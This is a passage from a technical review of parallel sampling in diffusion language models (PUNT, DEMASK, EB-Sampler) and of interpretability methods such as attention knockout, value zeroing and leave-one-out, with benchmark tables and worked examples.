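For two blanks, the entropy limit on mutual information described earlier means that if the model is nearly certain about either token, the two are close to independent under the model. Attention weights don't limit mutual information in this way, as the capital example shows.

In *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*, Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026) measured how much more the separate predictions show in practice. They ran the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA and Dream-Coder, a variant of Dream trained for programming, on blocks of four neighbouring tokens from Wikipedia articles and Python programs. To estimate a block's joint entropy, they revealed its tokens one at a time in 64 random orders, added up the entropies from the steps in each order, and averaged the totals. Subtracting this average from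 the sum of the separate entropies gives the total correlation.

On three of the four models, the best prediction from the separate distributions had a typical error of 0.74 to 1.17 bits. Guessing half of the upper limit gave errors 1.8 to 3.7 times as large. But an error of about one bit is as large as the whole dependence between the two blanks in the capital example. Most of the prediction's accuracy came from the upper limit, because the total correlation of real blocks was usually about half of that limit. So confidence rules detect dependence mainly by detecting uncertainty, which makes dependence possible.

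They also found that averaging confidence over a block predicted its total correlation better than using only the least confident token, as threshold rules like Fast-dLLM's do. The same held for margins and entropies, in all 24 comparisons. The instruction-tuned Dream-Coder was the exception to the overall result, with errors of 1.6 to 1.8 bits. On prose, its predictions fitted a single joint distribution so poorly that the estimate did not measure the loss from filling tokens in parallel. Even for the base models, the estimate was typically 0.4 to 1.1 bits too low on prose.

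The ADAS experiments test whether attention adds anything to confidence, which Asadov and colleagues did not do in their study of fixed blocks. The experiments can test this because one of the samplers, EB-Sampler, keeps adding blanks only while the upper limit above stays below a set value. With that value at 0.1, LLaDA solved 70.8% of the GSM8K problems in 136 passes, compared with 70.0% in 256 passes at one token per pass, and adding the attention penalty made almost no difference. With the value at 10, the limit is too loose to rule out serious conflicts, and the penalty raised LLaDA's accuracy on HumanEval from 9.8% to 23.2% while the number of passes fell from 33 to 24.

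## Testing influence by changing the input or the network

Researchers can test influence by making a change and rerunning the network, rather than inferring influence from attention weights. They can change the text, for instance by filling a blank, or keep the text and block part of the computation. Changing the text measures the effect of filling a blank, which is the information a sampler needs. Blocking part of the computation is more useful for finding out how information travels through the network.

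### PUNT on eight blanks

PUNT, the sampler of Azangulov and colleagues, starts with an ordinary pass. It draws a candidate token for every blank and sorts the blanks by the model's confidence. With eight blanks, ranks 1 to 8 receive the binary numbers 000 to 111, and each of the three digits defines one test pass. In that pass, PUNT tentatively fills the blanks that have a 0 at this digit, leaves the others empty, and checks how far the predictions at the empty blanks have moved from the original pass. It drops any blank whose KL divergence exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, and dropped blanks stay empty in later tests. A run might go as follows:

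| Test pass | Ranks filled tentatively | Ranks checked | Ranks dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 |
| Second digit | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 4 |
| Third digit | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2, 8 | none |

PUNT then fills ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 with the tokens it drew at the start. It has used four passes for six tokens, compared with six passes at one token per pass. (The paper's pseudocode conditions on the blanks under test instead of the others. This must be a misprint, because a filled blank has no prediction left to check.)

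The binary numbers ensure that PUNT compares every pair of accepted tokens. At the first digit where two ranks differ, the more confident blank has the 0, so PUNT fills it while checking the other. The blank ranked 1 has only zeros, so PUNT always keeps it.

However, PUNT never checks rank 8 against ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 together, so it can miss effects that appear only in combination, as in the earlier parity example. The first check of rank 8 also included rank 4, which PUNT later dropped, so the result relies on independence stability.

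The tentative text can also be unlike anything in the training data. PUNT draws candidates separately from the same pass, so the first test might place "France" and "London" in the same sentence. A prediction elsewhere may then change because the text is contradictory, not because the prediction depends on either word. This error makes PUNT slower than necessary, but contradictory text could also prevent a change that consistent text would have produced.

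### PUNT's sampling error and benchmark results

Azangulov and colleagues tested PUNT with thresholds $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.32. Its sampling error, the KL divergence at accepted tokens, stayed below the threshold. Compared with the other samplers, PUNT had a low average error and used few passes.

The plot of error by position shows only the median and the 5th to 95th percentile range, so it leaves out the largest errors. Small errors also add up. If a step fills 50 tokens and each has an expected divergence of 0.01 given the ones before it, the divergence of the whole group is 0.5.

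PUNT did best on long answers. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, it achieved up to 16% higher accuracy than the other samplers, including one that filled a single token per pass. Filling one token per pass causes no parallel sampling error, so PUNT's advantage over that sampler must come from something else, probably the order in which it filled the text. In one example, it had written an article's headings by step 9, while most of the text was still blank, and was filling in the details by step 18. The researchers suggest that details have little influence on headings, so headings pass the tests early.

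On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended tasks with two questions each, PUNT clearly outperformed the other samplers when all of them had few passes. With more passes, a sampler that simply spaces its tokens apart became competitive.

The advantage disappeared on GSM8K, HumanEval and MBPP, where answers had at most 512 tokens. PUNT still needed fewer steps than the other samplers, but with 512 blanks, each step takes ten passes (the original one and nine tests). PUNT therefore has to accept more than ten tokens per step to be faster than filling the blanks one at a time. On MBPP with LLaDA, it performed about as well as EB-Sampler for the same number of passes, although EB-Sampler runs no tests. Azangulov and colleagues suggest using PUNT only for the later part of an answer.

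PUNT was also used to generate protein sequences. A separate model that predicts protein structure gave them confidence scores about equal to or slightly higher than those for other samplers' sequences, but all the scores were low.

### DEMASK: predicting the change in advance

DEMASK, which Ringel and colleagues published in April 2026, replaces the test passes with a trained predictor. Its matrix contains the influence $D_{ij}$ defined earlier, which is how far revealing the token at $j$ is expected to move the prediction at $i$, measured in total variation distance. In the earlier coin toss example, the token $Y$ is "a" half of the time and leaves the toss $X$ fair. Otherwise it is "b" or "c" and moves the prediction by 0.5. The influence of $Y$ on $X$ is therefore 0.25, whichever token the sampler draws, but PUNT would measure no change if it had drawn "a".

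DEMASK builds a group of blanks by adding one blank at a time. It starts with the leftmost blank, considers only blanks where the model's confidence is high, and adds the one with the smallest total influence from the blanks already in the group. It stops when the sum of all these influences would exceed a limit $\tau$.

Suppose the limit is 0.04 and the first blank is A. A influences blank C by 0.005, the smallest influence available, so DEMASK adds C. A influences blank B by 0.010 and C influences it by 0.015, so adding B brings the sum to 0.03. If every remaining blank would add more than 0.01, DEMASK fills A, B and C.

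The theorem concerns the distance between the joint distribution $P$ of the group and the product $Q$ of the separate predictions. Let $s_1, \dots, s_k$ be the blanks in the order of selection. The assumption described earlier, that joint influence never exceeds the sum of the separate influences, is called sub-additivity:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(p(x_{s_t} \mid \text{visible text}),\; p(x_{s_t} \mid \text{visible text}, x_{s_1}, \dots, x_{s_{t-1}})\big)\big] \;\le\; \sum_{r<t} D_{s_t s_r}$$

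If this holds for every blank in the group, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \;\le\; \sum_{t=2}^{k} \sum_{r<t} D_{s_t s_r} \;\le\; \tau$$

The proof turns $P$ into $Q$ one blank at a time. Replacing the conditional prediction at $s_t$ with the separate one moves the distribution by exactly the left-hand side of the assumption. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $P$ to $Q$ is at most the sum of these moves.

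With $\tau = 0.04$, one can couple parallel and one-at-a-time sampling so that they choose the same tokens in a single pass at least 96% of the time. Over 25 passes, the permitted errors add up to 1, the largest possible total variation distance, so the theorem does not limit the error of an answer that takes 25 passes or more.

The assumption failed in fewer than 6% of cases in the earlier experiment on random sets, and the average margin by which it held grew with set size. However, DEMASK does not select its sets at random.

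Measuring $D_{ij}$ during generation would take far too many passes, so Ringel and colleagues measured changes in advance. They masked part of a known answer, revealed one sampled token at each blank in turn and recorded how far all the other predictions moved. With $m$ blanks, this takes $m+1$ passes. Doing so for 100,000 answers with five different maskings each took 3.5 hours on eight H200 processors. They then trained a predictor that uses the model's final vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$:

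$$\hat D_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h_i W_Q \cdot h_j W_K}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are new matrices, $d$ is the dimension of the vectors and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula resembles an attention score, but it has no softmax, so the values for one position don't have to sum to 1 and can all be close to zero. Unlike attention weights, these values are also trained to match a measured change in the prediction.

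One sampled token per blank is enough because training minimises squared error, and the average of the targets gives the lowest squared error. For the coin toss, the targets are 0 half the time and 0.5 the other half, so the predictor should learn 0.25. The predictor has about 26 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in Dream, which stays unchanged.

The table gives Dream's accuracy in percent, with the speed relative to the first row in brackets. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects:

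| Sampler | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per pass, lowest entropy first | 43.9 (1.0×) | 81.2 (1.0×) | 53.7 (1.0×) | 58.0 (1.0×) |
| One token per pass, left to right | 45.7 (1.3×) | 80.7 (1.1×) | 55.5 (1.3×) | 57.8 (1.5×) |
| Two tokens per pass, lowest entropy first | 39.7 (2.0×) | 76.7 (2.2×) | 31.1 (1.1×) | 43.8 (1.3×) |
| KLASS | 45.7 (1.3×) | 82.0 (1.1×) | 55.5 (1.1×) | 58.2 (1.6×) |
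| DEMASK | 47.5 (1.7×) | 82.8 (1.8×) | 54.9 (1.7×) | 57.6 (2.2×) |

DEMASK was 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast as the first sampler, with no clear loss of accuracy. Filling two tokens per pass while ignoring dependence lowered accuracy on every benchmark, including by more than 20 points on HumanEval.

Part of the speedup comes from a rule that every sampler followed in these tests, which was to fill the rest of the answer with end-of-sequence tokens as soon as it drew one. This rule probably explains why left-to-right filling was faster than the first sampler, even though both filled one token per pass. DEMASK was about 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as left-to-right filling. Its gain on MMLU-Pro is larger than the statistical error, but the differences on the two programming benchmarks are not. Ringel and colleagues chose the settings on GSM8K and tested only Dream. Any other model would need its own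 predictor.

### Reading the prediction at the right position

Experiments that change the text also depend on reading the right output. LLaDA's output at a position predicts the token at that position, whereas Dream's predicts the token at the *next* one. Asadov and colleagues tested the effect of reading Dream's predictions from the wrong position. With the right outputs, higher confidence went with fewer errors in parallel filling (rank correlations of −0.66 and −0.69 in two versions of the model). With the wrong outputs, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.19, which would suggest that confidence is useless for predicting errors.

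The mistake is easy to miss because the program still produces plausible numbers. Asadov and colleagues recommend hiding some known tokens and checking which output gives them the highest probability. For Dream and LLaDA, the correct output's advantage was at least 6.9 bits, a factor of more than 100 in probability.

### Attention knockout

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout, which blocks one position from attending to another without changing the text. The method sets the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of several neighbouring layers, and measures how much the probability of the original answer falls.

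"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested two left-to-right models, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, on about 1,200 factual sentences each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". Blocking the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 or five of GPT-J lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. The drop was largest when the blocked layers were in the middle and upper part of the network. Blocking attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

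A further experiment on GPT-2 shows a relay in a trained model. The researchers blocked attention to all but one of the subject's tokens. The prediction usually survived if the last position could still attend to the subject's last token, but otherwise its probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. In the example, the last position does not need to attend to "Beats" directly in those layers because the vector at "Music" already contains the necessary information. Forcing an attention weight to zero can therefore leave the prediction intact even though the answer depends on that word.

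When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the non-subject words in only one layer of GPT-2, the probability hardly changed, but blocking it across wider windows of layers had larger effects. They point out that information may already have passed between the two positions in an earlier layer. A small effect from blocking only a few layers is therefore weak evidence that one token does not influence another.

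Large effects can also be misleading. Blocking the first position usually lowered the probability substantially regardless of which token was there, as expected if that position is an attention sink. When the researchers left the first position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the other words shrank from about 20% to less than 5%.

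*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes that a knockout before the softmax redistributes the blocked weight to other tokens. A prediction may therefore change because the position lost information or because it received more from elsewhere. To separate these two causes, the researchers also blocked attention between the same item and an unrelated group of people, which should have had no effect if the connection they found was specific. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) likewise blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers as a control.

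In models that also process images, *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked attention from the position that gives the answer to the question. With the question placed last in the prompt, accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%. The tokens between the question and the answer already contained information from the question from earlier layers, and the answer position could still attend to them. The experiment therefore measures what the direct connection adds to this indirect path, not the question's total influence.

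*Thought Anchors* (2025) applies the method to long chains of reasoning. It suppresses attention to one sentence and measures the KL divergence at later tokens, to isolate direct effects between sentences. The paper compares the results with those from resampling, which regenerates a sentence and continues from there. Resampling includes indirect effects and keeps the computation intact, but it is less precise about which later sentence depends on which earlier one.

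*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) blocked parts of the prompt in windows of five layers and warns that the result depends on the parts and layers chosen. It reports effects as a percentage of the answer's original log probability, so the same absolute change appears larger in a more confident model. The paper did not use these results as its main evidence.

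### Value zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposed value zeroing, which replaces the value vector at position $j$ with zeros in every head of one layer without changing that layer's attention weights. The method then compares the layer's output at position $i$ with and without this change, using cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two vectors. Because the comparison comes after the residual connection, the normalisation and the feedforward network, it includes their effects on the contribution from $j$.

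Removing the token from the layer's input would also change its query and key, and thus the weights. Value zeroing avoids this and measures only the token's content. The earlier example of a comma with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.01, and a noun with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 2, shows how much the choice matters:

| Change | Output at $i$ | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.209 | – |
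| Value zeroing of the comma | 0.200 | 0.009 |
| Knockout of the comma | 2.000 | 1.791 |

Geva and colleagues remark that zeroing the values blocks information in effectively the same way as their knockout. Both stop the comma's content from reaching $i$, but the knockout also shifts the comma's weight to the noun, and in this example it produces a difference about 200 times as large as zeroing does.

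One test of value zeroing used sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of another. In "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", the word "pictures" requires "do", not "does". BERT chose the correct form 96% of the time, so it must have used such words. Of the methods tested for measuring how a layer mixes tokens, value zeroing gave these words the largest share of the total score at the blank. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. A low attention weight from the blank therefore did not show that a word was irrelevant, even when the right answer depended on that word alone.

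Value zeroing covers one layer at a time, so it does not show whether later layers discard the change or whether the information reaches $i$ by another route. It also holds the attention weights fixed, whereas a sampler that fills a blank changes the key at that position and may change the weights considerably.

### Leave-one-out and its approximations

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied leave-one-out to BERT. They removed each token in turn with a mask that stops every position from attending to it in any layer. The token then cannot affect the prediction, by the path condition for masks. Removing it leaves a gap in the text, and You and colleagues acknowledge that such a text may differ from the model's training data.

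Because leave-one-out needs one pass per token, researchers have looked for methods that estimate its result from a single run. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the quantities that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the input tokens. You and colleagues show with a simple product that the result can depend on how a program arranges the same calculation. Let $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with values 2, 3 and 4, so that $y = 24$, and let each multiplication split the score equally between its two factors:

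| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Score of $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP on $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP on $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Leave-one-out gives the same result for both arrangements because it depends only on inputs and outputs. But its scores add up to 72, because removing any one factor reduces the whole product to 0. The scores add up to too little when the output is the larger of two inputs and both are 5. Removing either one changes nothing, so both score 0, but removing both lowers the output from 5 to 0. Two words that carry the same information can therefore both appear irrelevant.

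You and colleagues compared several methods with leave-one-out in BERT models that judge the sentiment of film reviews. The table gives the average correlation, which is 1 if the scores are proportional:

| Method | Single sentences (SST) | Whole reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

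Rollout did far better in Abnar and Zuidema's experiment, where its rank correlation with measured influence was 0.71 for a smaller model on a grammatical task. This agreement evidently varies a lot between models and tasks.

The two versions of LRP differ mainly in how they treat attention weights. CP-LRP holds the weights constant and assigns all relevance to the value vectors, whereas AttnLRP also traces relevance back through the softmax using a linear approximation. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation largely to this approximation, which, like the gradients discussed earlier, can fail when a token is removed entirely. Even CP-LRP is too inaccurate to replace leave-one-out.

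*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) divides the final scores of a left-to-right model into one part for each input token and a remainder. Subtracting a token's part gives a prediction without its contribution, and this requires only a single pass through the model. In a model with 125 million parameters, the resulting change in log probability correlated only weakly with attention weights. The correlation was highest in the first layer, where the vectors at different positions have not yet mixed.

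The parts add up exactly to the original scores only because the method keeps the attention weights and other quantities at their current values. The result can therefore differ from what the model would predict if it ran without the token, just as value zeroing differs from a knockout in the comma example.

### When other components compensate

When researchers disable part of a network, the rest may make up for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer during factual recall increased another attention layer's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation, called self-repair, for individual heads in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of ordinary text, and in models of other sizes and families. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete. A small effect after a knockout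 may mean that the component was unimportant or that others compensated for its loss.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some components always counteract others, and that no component takes over when another is removed. Suppose component A adds 5 to the score of the right answer and component B always adds −0.4 times A's contribution, which is −2. The total is 3. If a researcher removes A, B's contribution rises from −2 to 0, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. B seems to have compensated for 2 of the 5 points, although it performed the same calculation as before.

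To test this, the researchers gradually varied the signal in a few neurons instead of deleting it. They used four models that had to judge statements as true or false, and in each model one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The contributions of other components changed roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas they should have stayed level at first and then jumped if those components switched on only after a loss. Lines fitted to the contributions at three signal strengths predicted those at strengths in between well, and 68 of the 81 components tested followed this proportional pattern reliably. Of those 68, 52 worked against the signal and 16 passed it on, though that ratio reflects how the researchers selected the components.

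The same work shows why the size of a change matters. Suppose a neuron has a value of 9 for true statements and 7 for false ones. Replacing the 9 with a 7 changes it by 2, but replacing it with zero changes it by 9 and puts it far outside its normal range. Value zeroing may have this problem too, because a vector of zeros may be unlike any value vector the model normally produces. Ahmad and colleagues also found that, for small changes, altering two important neurons together could affect other components more than the sum of the effects of altering each alone. Most of their evidence comes from the true-or-false task. In a second test, GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences with the right name, and seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same pattern, all of them working against the signal. These experiments altered individual components, not the attention between particular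 tokens, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to attention knockouts.

Compensation is a source of error for knockouts and value zeroing, but not for methods such as PUNT that fill a blank and rerun the intact network. The network will make the same adjustments during generation as it does in such a test, so they belong in the result.

### What each method guarantees

A knockout or value zeroing gives a result for the text, the connections and the layers that the researcher tested, and neither offers a guarantee for other cases. The methods a sampler could use to decide whether to fill blanks together differ in how far their guarantees reach:

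| Basis for the decision | What it guarantees | Conditions and limits | Extra passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask with no path between the blanks | Filling one blank cannot change the prediction at the other, whatever the tokens | The mask must stay the same after the blanks are filled | None |
| DEMASK's theorem | Filling the group at once stays within $\tau$ of filling it one token at a time | Exact influences and sub-additivity | One for every possible token at every blank |
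| PUNT's test | Each prediction moved by at most $\varepsilon$ in the tests it passed | Only the tokens drawn and the groups tested | About $\log_2$ of the number of blanks |
| DEMASK's trained predictor | No guarantee for a particular pair | Accuracy depends on how similar the text is to the training data | None |

The fixed mask provides the strongest guarantee, but only about the model's own predictions, which can be independent even if the tokens depend on each other in real texts. It is useful when the developer already knows that two texts are unrelated, as with separate documents in one training sequence. When the dependence between two blanks is unknown, a sampler has to measure or estimate it. PUNT then provides a narrower guarantee, and DEMASK's predictor provides none for that particular pair.
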